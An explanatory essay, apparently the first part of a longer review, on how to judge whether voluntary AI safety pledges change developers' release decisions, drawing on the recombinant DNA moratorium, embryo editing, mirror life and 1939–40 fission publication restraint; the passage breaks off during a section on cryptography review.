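# Do Voluntary Safety Pledges Change What AI Developers Release?

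## Safety pledges, release decisions and how an effect is measured

AI companies largely decide for themselves which of their systems the public may use, and on what terms. Since 2023 many have made public promises about those decisions, such as to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it and hold it back if the tests go badly. A pledge is a public promise about conduct that no court or regulator can enforce when the signer makes it. Biologists and physicists made such promises decades before AI companies did. Supporters hope pledges change what laboratories and firms release. Checking whether signers kept their word is not enough to show that effect, because a signer can keep a promise that required nothing new.

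A voluntary pledge may still carry some legal risk. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the July 2023 commitments had no enforcement terms, but that a company that broke them could still face the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, for deceiving the public. Such a case would rest on the misleading statement, not on any legal duty to run safety tests.

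### Four forms of pledge

A research moratorium is an agreed, usually temporary, halt to a specified kind of research. It takes effect well before release, since research that isn't done produces no results to publish. Scientists can also continue the research but sign a community statement on how they will conduct it, as protein designers did in 2024 for AI tools in their field. A company can make a promise to a government or write a safety framework, which is a set of published rules for testing its own models and deciding what safeguards they need. Most frameworks name capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop.

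These forms overlap. Companies that signed the 2024 AI Seoul Summit commitments promised governments they would publish safety frameworks, so a single framework can fulfil one pledge and contain several more. Any pledge can also be unilateral, meaning it holds whatever rivals do, or conditional, meaning it holds only if rivals do the same.

The form a voluntary pledge takes affects how its results should be judged. Most of the careful thinking about this comes from pollution control, where governments have long experimented with voluntary programmes. Harrison, in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, separates agreements that a government negotiates with industry, open challenges that any firm may join, and programmes that industry runs itself. A finding about one kind may not hold for another. Negotiated agreements, for instance, often come with a threat of regulation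 if they fail. Harrison is most sceptical of programmes whose sponsors evaluate themselves, and compares them to students who both write and mark their own exam. The comparison fits AI safety frameworks rather well. AI laboratories define the risks, choose the tests and revise the commitments on their own, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance.

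The main AI pledges fall within a few years. Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more signed within about a year. Anthropic and OpenAI also published their first safety frameworks in 2023. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) followed in May 2024, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twenty signers. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). In early December, several developers signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

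### What a developer can hold back

Release practice covers what a developer publishes or offers, to whom, when, and with which parts held back. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranged the options on a scale from fully closed to fully open, using systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022. At the closed end, the developer withholds the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists. A developer can also delay and then release everything it had planned to, in which case a count of what was eventually released would not show the delay.

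Staged release means releasing a system in steps, with time to watch for harm between them. A developer can release larger versions over time, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it released its text generator GPT-2 in four successively larger versions over nine months. A developer can also widen access in steps. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested starting with research papers and the general design, then letting people query the model, and publishing the model itself last. Leaks can disrupt such plans. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service, but Solaiman reports that the model leaked 12 days later, before the planned release.

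With restricted access, a developer offers a system only to approved users, who usually send queries to a model that stays on the developer's computers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) uses the researcher Toby Shevlane's term "structured access" for controlled interfaces that let the developer enforce rules of use, monitor what people do and revoke their access. With open weights, the developer publishes the numbers that the model acquired in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and modify the model independently. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses that the developer can then neither withdraw the model nor see what people do with it. A pledge to withhold weights therefore has to take effect before they are published, while a pledge about a hosted service can still affect that service a year after launch.

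A developer can also release a model without the data or methods behind it. Solaiman distinguishes parts that help outsiders analyse risk, such as training data and test results, from parts that help them build a copy, such as training code and configuration settings. Developers may withhold these parts because they fear misuse, but also because of trade secrets, privacy or competition. It is therefore hard to trace the influence of a pledge, since a company keeping one may leave out the same files as a company protecting its competitive advantage.

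The mildest option is to publish a system card, a document released with a model that describes its tests, limits and safeguards. The 2023 White House commitments included similar public reports. A pledge could lead developers to publish many more system cards without changing when any model is released or to whom.

### Compliance, change and effect

Compliance means the signer did what it promised. Change means it acted differently after signing than before. Effect is the difference between what the signer did and what it would have done without the pledge.

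Compliance is easiest to judge when a promise names a visible act and a date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signers of the September 2026 accord agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, so anyone will be able to check in January whether they did. The 2023 promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" can't be checked this way because it names neither a visible act nor a date.

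Measuring change requires a record from before the pledge, and often there is none. Harrison cites a European Commission study of 137 voluntary environmental agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results and 47 did not require monitoring at all. Measuring a pledge's effect is harder still, because it requires a "business-as-usual" baseline, which nobody can observe and which must be estimated from market forces, other policies and the firm's own plans. Harrison thinks evaluations that only compare conduct with an earlier year tend to overstate what the programme achieved.

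High compliance can even be a sign that a promise was easy to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, made this argument about treaties, which states mostly obey although enforcement is rare. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the school orchestras. She attends concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by three quarters, and in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearse less may be playing easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and seldom put much effort into negotiating ones they expect to break.

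Downs and colleagues therefore judge an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. They also use a model to explain why deep agreements are hard to sustain. Two countries each start with a tariff of 100 percent and agree to cut it, and each can punish cheating by raising its tariff again. A 5 percent cut holds if the punishment lasts two periods. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. Even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating when the agreed cut exceeds about 37 percent.

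If the model also applies to pledges, which by definition begin without legal punishment, signers will keep shallow promises and avoid or break deep ones. However, it is a stylised model of tariffs, and a company's staff, customers and investors may punish it informally. The prediction is still a good reason to ask how much a promise required before crediting signers for keeping it.

### A worked comparison

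The following figures are invented. Suppose some AI companies promise to publish a safety test report with each new model and others do not, and someone records the share of each group that publishes these reports before and after the promise.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signers | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| Non-signers | 20% | 30% | +10 points |

Compliance is 80%, since that share of signers did what they promised. The change among signers is 20 percentage points. Non-signers rose by 10 points without promising anything, so the estimated effect of the pledge is the remainder:

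(80 − 60) − (30 − 20) = 10 points.

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. If we compared the two groups only after the pledge, 80% against 30%, we would attribute the whole 50-point gap to the pledge, even though the groups already differed by 40 points before anyone signed.

The estimate assumes that, without the pledge, the signers' rate would have risen by the same 10 points as the non-signers' rate, to 70%. The table cannot confirm this, and there are other ways the two groups could have moved alike. The non-signers' rate grew by half. If the signers' rate had also grown by half, it would have reached 90%, and the pledge would appear to have *reduced* publication by 10 points. The non-signers also closed one eighth of the gap between their rate and 100%. If the signers had done the same, they would have reached 65%, and the estimated effect would be 15 points. Several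 years of earlier figures would help in choosing between these assumptions, if they showed how the two groups had moved before the pledge.

The comparison also fails if the pledge influences companies that did not sign. Matisoff (2015) argues that voluntary environmental programmes can spread good practice to non-participating firms and shift industry norms, and that the usual statistical methods do not detect this. In the invented example, non-signers may have begun publishing because the signers had made it normal. Subtracting their 10 points would then remove part of the pledge's effect.

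### Why real cases rarely allow this comparison

There are very few companies to study. Sixteen signed the White House commitments of 2023, and six signed the accord of 2026. In a group of six, one company changing its decision moves the group's rate by 17 percentage points. There are even fewer good comparison companies, because when most leading developers sign a pledge, few similar companies remain outside it.

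Companies also decide for themselves whether to sign. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih warn in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* that the decision to join a programme may be correlated with the outcomes an evaluator wants to measure. The subtraction in the worked example removes a fixed gap between the groups, but it doesn't correct for differences in how the companies were already changing. For example, a developer that had just hired a large testing team might sign readily, and would have published more reports the following year even without the pledge.

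Selection can make a programme's effect look larger or smaller than it is. Harrison describes a dispute over energy-saving programmes in which some analysts held that participants were the people who could save energy at the lowest cost, which exaggerates a programme's success. Another replied that participants might be those with the most left to gain, who would have saved less than non-participants without the programme, which understates its success. This second pattern seemed to matter mostly where programmes paid subsidies. AI pledges offer recognition and goodwill instead, so overestimating their effect seems the more likely mistake.

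*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 signers on what they had publicly disclosed. The companies that signed in July 2023 scored higher on average than those that signed that September, though both groups had had over 15 months to act. The researchers suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better, but they could not test this because they had no scores from before the pledge.

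Some pledges commit companies to things they already do. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 signers reported their models' capabilities, which they attributed to market forces. A company selling a model benefits from listing what it can do. Companies were also restricting access to their models before the pledges. Solaiman found that closed and limited access to language models had become more common since 2019, particularly for powerful models from large companies. A fall in open releases after the White House commitments of July 2023 could therefore be part of that earlier trend.

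Another problem is confounding, where an outside event affects conduct at the same time as the pledge and may also have prompted the pledge. The accord of September 2026, for example, followed a series of AI cybersecurity incidents, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. These included a breach at the AI company Hugging Face over which OpenAI faced a class-action lawsuit. Anthropic was warning prospective shareholders about unpredictable legal claims, and state legislatures were still writing their own AI rules. The signers have until 31 January 2027 to set up internal controls, and LaCasse reports no known penalty for missing the date. If they tighten their controls, the accord will be one possible explanation among several. Comparing them with non-signers would help only if the incidents and lawsuits affected both groups equally,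 but the lawsuit against OpenAI mainly affects that company.

The effect of a pledge is especially hard to separate from the threat of regulation, because the threat may be why the pledge works at all. A company that keeps its pledge to forestall a law is responding to both. In *Motivating without Mandates*, Coglianese and Nash review environmental programmes and conclude that the most effective ones depend on community pressure and regulatory threats, and that where studies detect an effect, it is generally small.

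Without a usable comparison group, the better evidence comes from particular decisions. If a company's dated records showed that it had planned a release and then postponed it because its own framework required further safeguards, that would be stronger evidence of cause than a high compliance score. Companies seldom publish such records. Wang and colleagues recommend that signers report what they did about each commitment, for instance six months after making it, partly to make clear whether the commitment changed what they did.

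## Agreed pauses in research: recombinant DNA, embryo editing and mirror life

In 1974, some of the scientists who had developed recombinant DNA worried that the new technique might create disease organisms by accident, and they asked the rest of their field to hold off certain experiments until someone had assessed the danger. The technique splices a piece of DNA from one organism into DNA from another, often so that bacteria will copy the result. As far as anyone knows, the field held off the experiments. Scientists who joined the pause left some of the evidence that AI companies seldom publish, including letters about the experiments they were giving up.

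### The 1974 letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He planned to put the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and one of the instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) recounts that Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* step that autumn. A co-worker's departure the next spring made the postponement indefinite.

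Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen joined two plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Their method made it far easier to combine DNA from different species. Scientists who heard about it at a conference in June 1973 voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee. By then other laboratories were requesting plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg was shocked to learn that some of them planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up.

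The committee published its request in July 1974. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- building plasmids that might give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance they did not already have;
- linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself.

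The eleven signers asked colleagues only to "carefully weigh" experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria, so a good deal of recombinant DNA work could continue. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that the pause would delay worthwhile research.

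### Did scientists keep to it?

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, say the pause was "universally observed". Both helped bring it about, so they are not neutral, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says the same, and notes that many scientists protested. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, concludes only that nobody knows of a violation. This wording is safer because the pause had no inspections and no register of experiments.

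There is also some evidence, which is rarer, that the letter changed what researchers did. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent the signers a 16-page memorandum and distributed hundreds of copies. In it Curtiss pledged to stop experiments of the first type "that I was currently engaged in" and not to begin any of the second. Curtiss stopped the work because of the letter. Together with the plasmid requests that shocked Berg, this makes it likely that some laboratories would have run the deferred experiments in 1974 without the letter. In the terms that Downs and colleagues use for treaties, the pause was deep for those few laboratories and shallow for most other biologists, who had no such experiments planned.

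Virologists did not always keep such promises. In the early 1970s an NIH scientist, Andrew Lewis, persuaded the agency to share certain hybrid viruses only with outside researchers who signed a memorandum on precautions. Fredrickson reports that some recipients then failed to honour it. Scientists' good character is therefore not enough to explain why they observed the 1974 pause.

### From Asilomar to rules tied to money

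About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end. On the last morning they voted overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) replaced the pause with a system in which experimenters would estimate how dangerous a new organism might be and use a matching level of containment.

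| Level | When to use it | Main precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Researchers can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be slight | Lab coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The organism is new, but probably no more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth, laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | The organism could plausibly cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, and bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
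| High | Disease or disruption could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, and rigorously tested bacteria confined to the laboratory |

Experiments with frog DNA usually called for low-risk containment, while those with monkey DNA called for moderate containment because monkey DNA was more likely to carry hidden viruses that infect people. Safety depended as much on the bacteria as on the building, and participants expected to breed strains and plasmids so weak outside the laboratory that an escape would do little harm. A few experiments stayed off limits, including those with DNA from highly dangerous germs, those with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

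NIH's new advisory committee adopted these rules for federally supported laboratories within a day of the meeting's end. The full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar rules and bound NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors, according to NIH (1976). The agency's director also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their containment measures. Other federal agencies then agreed to apply the guidelines to the research they funded. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the guidelines never became law, but an agency could enforce them on anyone who took federal money.

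The known breaches date from this later period. In January 1977 the advisory committee provisionally approved a plasmid called pBR322, but researchers could not use it until NIH's director had certified it. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, apparently missed the distinction and used it to clone the rat insulin gene. Cook-Deegan describes the breach as initially inadvertent, but also reports that Ullrich had known since 4 February that the plasmid was uncertified. Ullrich confirmed the cloning on 2 March and destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, then cloned the gene again with a certified plasmid. The laboratory's directors announced the second cloning in May without mentioning the first.

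A reporter at *Science* revealed the breach on 30 September, after it had stayed out of the press for about seven months, roughly the length of the voluntary pause. A similar lapse in 1974 could easily have gone unnoticed, especially since there were no certification records to check it against.

Researchers who did not comply with the guidelines could lose funding. NIH held up Charles Thomas's funds for recombinant work at Harvard for five months over missing paperwork, although investigators found that he had followed the safety rules. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy after telling both that the treatment would not include it. Cline resigned as department head and lost several grants.

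### Why the pause may have held

Several conditions probably helped, though one case cannot show which of them mattered. The field was small, and the signers were central to it. Boyer and Cohen, who had developed the method, both signed, and newcomers were requesting plasmids from established laboratories. Someone who wanted to ignore the pause might have needed help from a person who had called for the pause.

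The request was also narrow. Biologists could usually tell whether an experiment was on the list, and they knew that a meeting would review the list within months. But small errors in such a list can do damage. *Nature* dropped a word when it printed the request, and the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson concluded that the committee had banned his long-running research. He complained in the next issue and was still criticising the effort after Asilomar.

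Berg had dropped his own experiment three years before asking others to drop theirs. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that scientists in the dispute tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had threatened his own research. Berg's example probably carried more weight because of this bias.

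Funders are harder to credit with the pause itself. NIH paid most of the cost of Asilomar, and scientists could guess that it would soon write rules, but in 1974 there were no rules under which anyone could lose a grant. The risk of losing funding better explains compliance with the 1976 guidelines, but only partly, since companies that took no federal money followed them too. Grace attributes the companies' compliance to social pressure.

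Publication may also have helped. Academic biologists earn credit by publishing first, and they would have struggled to publish a deferred experiment without exposing the breach.

### What Asilomar left out

On the third day of the conference, participants received an open letter from the activist group Science for the People. Its signers, who included the geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own, and wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The organisers had excluded the genetic engineering of humans and the use of the technique in weapons from the agenda. Critics complained that the organisers had also left out experts in health and the environment, so the decision was left to the people with most to gain from resuming the research.

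The critics also suspected that the scientists were regulating themselves to keep Congress from doing so. Good evidence supports at least part of this. Grace found that many scientists feared outside regulation, and Fredrickson says a panel of lawyers alarmed the participants on the last evening with talk of negligence suits and workplace regulators. The scientists went into the final session more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves.

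Berg and Singer reply that they left ethics out deliberately. The meeting was short, applications such as altering human embryos were remote, and the danger of an escaped organism seemed more urgent. They count the absence of legislation as a success. Guidelines could start strict and be relaxed as experiments proved safe, and by 1995 most recombinant work needed no regulation.

The two sides therefore agree on much of what happened but disagree about whether it was good. Asilomar was only one reason that the sixteen bills introduced in Congress over several years failed. Cook-Deegan attributes their failure partly to the advisory committee, which had begun to admit non-scientists, but also to growing evidence that the hazards were small, the first useful results and hard lobbying by microbiologists. Secrecy may have helped too. When Congress was debating the bills in the spring of 1977,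 the San Francisco laboratory knew about its breach but the public did not. Cook-Deegan thinks disclosure then might have produced a stricter law. Some local politicians were unwilling to leave the matter to scientists. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own three-month moratorium in July 1976 and later extended it, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts.

A pause can change what scientists do even if they adopt it to head off a law. Their motive matters more to how much they are willing to give up. The 1974 pause did not require scientists to shut down a large part of their field, and Grace doubts that those at Asilomar would have done so just because they sensed a moderate risk to the public, given how much they wanted to continue.

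### Embryo editing and the limits of a statement

Scientists have since paused other research, including work on H5N1 bird flu, but on embryo editing they asked for something vaguer than a pause. In December 2015, science academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit on human gene editing. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, chaired the organising committee. The committee's closing statement addressed heritable editing, which makes changes to an embryo, egg or sperm that later generations would inherit. The committee said it would be irresponsible to use such editing to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed on the proposed use. Laboratory research on embryos could continue.

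The statement had no end date and named no body to decide when society had reached a consensus. It also left room for disagreement about how strict the restriction was. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases under strict conditions.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several scientists abroad had known something about the work beforehand. The Associated Press later reported that He had told the Nobel laureate Craig Mello about the pregnancy in April 2018. Mello objected by email but did not alert the public. Researchers at Stanford had also heard about He's plans, and the university later cleared them of involvement. Pollack's private objection by telephone had been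 enough in 1971 because Berg was willing to be talked out of his experiment, but He Jiankui was not willing to be talked out of his. The 2015 statement also gave no obvious place to report the work to those who knew about it.

A binding rule might not have stopped He either. Chinese health regulations already forbade what he did, and Chinese investigators found that he had used a forged ethics approval and deliberately evaded supervision. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China then made it a crime to implant edited embryos, under an amendment that took effect in 2021. In March 2019, before the verdict, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, had called for a global moratorium of fixed length, after which each country would decide for itself.

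Cook-Deegan had warned two decades earlier that moratoria "work well in general but may be violated by isolated individuals", citing Cline as an example. Nobody knows how many clinics would have tried embryo editing without the 2015 statement, so one violation does not show that it had no effect. But by 2018 the method was cheap and widely available, and whoever used it first could expect fame. A pause that depends on every capable person holding back is weak in those conditions, and the edits to the children's genes cannot be undone.

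### Mirror bacteria, from 2024 to 2026

The newest of these pauses concerns mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. They would have mirror-image proteins and left-handed DNA, instead of the right-handed DNA of all known life, and immune systems and antibiotics might fail to stop them. On 12 December 2024 researchers published a 299-page report on the danger. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), they asked funders to commit to not supporting mirror life research and asked scientists to pause it. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers" (quoted in Common Dreams). The recommendation covered even bacteria with engineered safety features, so it went further than the Asilomar rules, which relied on weakened bacteria to make most experiments acceptable.

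Some of the authors had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, they believe that nobody is actively trying to make mirror bacteria. Several US funders have said that they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, or that the synthetic biology they fund should avoid enabling it. Two of the conditions that may have helped in 1974 are therefore present again: leaders have given up their own work, and funders support the request.

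It is less clear that the warning has changed much so far. BBC Science Focus reports that projects on mirror life had received money from the European Union, the United States and China, some as recently as 2019. Experts think the technical obstacles would take another 10 to 30 years to overcome, so researchers give up little by stopping now. Some of the warning's authors also stopped their own work before publishing it, so the published warning cannot have caused them to stop, although their private discussions might have.

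The harder decisions concern research that would bring mirror life closer without creating it. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) names mirror genomes and full sets of mirror proteins as possible precursors, and states that scientists "have begun early work towards creating mirror bacteria". This is hard to reconcile with the belief, expressed in the report, that nobody is trying to create them. The two documents may differ over what counts as early work, since researchers also study mirror molecules as possible medicines. At the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which the people who wrote the report convene meetings, warned that other kinds of research might inadvertently open the way to mirror life.

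Most of the activity since 2024 has been discussion. The National Academies held a workshop at the fund's request and published the proceedings in 2026, and the Institut Pasteur and the University of Manchester also hosted events. One proposal for firmer controls, in slides published by the National Academies, is to monitor purchases of mirror DNA fragments. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* proposes screening the customers who buy critical materials and using an existing compact among funders to restrict money for high-risk work. Controls like these would let suppliers and funders withhold cooperation that the work needs. If the controls take effect before anyone is close to creating mirror life, they will not have to stop groups already competing to do it.

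### Which conditions AI companies share

There are few leading AI developers, just as there were few leading gene-splicing laboratories. Grace wrote in 2015 that AI researchers, unlike the biologists of 1974, rarely led efforts to reduce the risks of AI, but the companies building the most capable systems now sign safety pledges themselves. Their reasons to sign are also similar to the biologists', since they face lawsuits and possible new laws.

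AI developers lack a funder like NIH. Investors and customers pay for commercial AI, so no public agency can stop a project by withdrawing a grant. US policy on in vitro fertilisation shows the risk. The federal government refused to fund such research for most of the period from 1974 to 1997, and Cook-Deegan found that the work moved to private clinics, where officials could neither control nor monitor it. Biotechnology companies did follow the NIH guidelines voluntarily, which gives some hope that AI companies would keep similar commitments. But the guidelines allowed most of the biotechnology companies' work to proceed, and keeping an AI company's main product off the market would be a much greater sacrifice.

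An AI company also gives up more by stopping than Berg did. He could postpone one experiment and carry on with others, but a company that holds back its best model may lose customers to a rival within months. Few company pledges have the fixed scope and early review date of the 1974 request, although the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training had an end date.

AI companies can also keep secrets more easily than biologists could. A biologist who hid a forbidden experiment gave up the credit for it, whereas a company can profit from a model it uses internally and never announces. Outsiders can check a promise not to release a model more easily than a promise not to train one, because public releases are harder to hide. But a single developer that publishes its model's weights can defeat a pause that all the others keep.

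## Agreements to withhold or delay publication, from nuclear fission to GPT-2

Scientists who have made a dangerous discovery can agree not to publish it. The authors can hold the paper back, a referee can alert the editor, or a journal can delay printing or ask the authors to cut the methods. These steps only delay disclosure until another group makes the same discovery and publishes it. In 1939, physicists tried and failed to withhold the first results on nuclear chain reactions. They had more success when they tried again a year later.

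### Fission research in 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking since 1933 about a chain reaction, in which particles released by one atomic nucleus break up others, which release more particles. He feared that it could be used to make a bomb. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that researchers share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and one or two other countries. Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on interviews and the physicists' letters, that leading British physicists were unenthusiastic because they thought Szilard's reaction unworkable and secrecy alien to science.

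In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that neutrons could split uranium atoms. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough new neutrons. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that scientists in New York might propose holding back publication and that a cable would follow if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about fission and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so in March Joliot's group published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

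The Columbia group had independently found the same thing. It sent its papers to *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi then reluctantly asked the journal to hold them. When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each split released, which would determine whether the reaction could sustain itself.

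At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that physicists could keep important results from military experts.

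Joliot replied that the plan was "very reasonable" but too late, because the American press had reported the Washington group's work on 24 February. Szilard pointed out that this work concerned a different, harmless release of neutrons. Joliot cabled on 7 April that he would publish anyway.

Joliot's team later recalled several reasons for not joining the pact. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and thought atomic bombs were many years away. Nuclear power seemed much closer, and the team might struggle to get money to develop it if others published first. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. In the official US account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth instead blames a letter that *Physical Review* printed because it had been submitted before all the Americans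 joined. Weart's explanation is more convincing, since Joliot cited the press report in his own cable.

*Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission on 22 April. The estimate led one British physicist to warn his government, and German physicists wrote to their education ministry and war office. Almost everyone Szilard's friends approached had agreed to cooperate, but one refusal defeated the plan.

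### Review through American journals in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American physicists mostly continued to publish. A US government committee on uranium did little about this, and at its April 1940 meeting an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In a letter dated 14 February, Physical Review (1940) confirmed that it would hold his paper on chain reactions in uranium and carbon until he released it. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard thought it unfair to ask this of young physicists without compensation, and suggested paying them extra.

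The most valuable secret was probably Anderson and Fermi's measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many, and the measurement showed that carbon would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, also asked. Later in 1940, German scientists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it.

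In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a description of the first step towards making plutonium, without realising its relevance to bombs. Louis Turner at Princeton had just worked out where that step could lead, and had agreed to delay his own paper. Scientists as far away as Britain protested at the Berkeley publication.

The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, who had persuaded the National Research Council to set up a committee on publications. Weart dates this to about the beginning of June, and Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April. Breit asked journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The committee would approve harmless papers for publication and circulate sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. He expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and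 an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission.

The war explains Breit's success better than the promise of credit does, since the 1939 plan had offered something similar. Ernest Lawrence, the leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier, but that American scientists were now "essentially on a war basis". The French had also stopped publishing for reasons of their own, so Breit did not need Joliot's consent. And he could work through a few editors and an official scientific body, whereas Szilard had relied on personal letters and cables.

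Weart does not say how many papers the committee approved or withheld. But Szilard, Turner and Anderson held back papers they had already written, which is good evidence that the restrictions changed what physicists published. Secrecy could also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

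### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

Researchers had less reason to cooperate in peacetime. In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish powerful new encryption methods, in a field that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had largely had to itself. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, worried that open research would make both jobs harder. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes what followed.

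In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society by letter that papers at its conference might break arms export law. The society held the conference anyway, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would support them legally. The NSA denied any part in the letter. That autumn George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, applied for a patent on an encryption device, and six months later the government ordered him to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The government lifted the order in June 1978 after protests.

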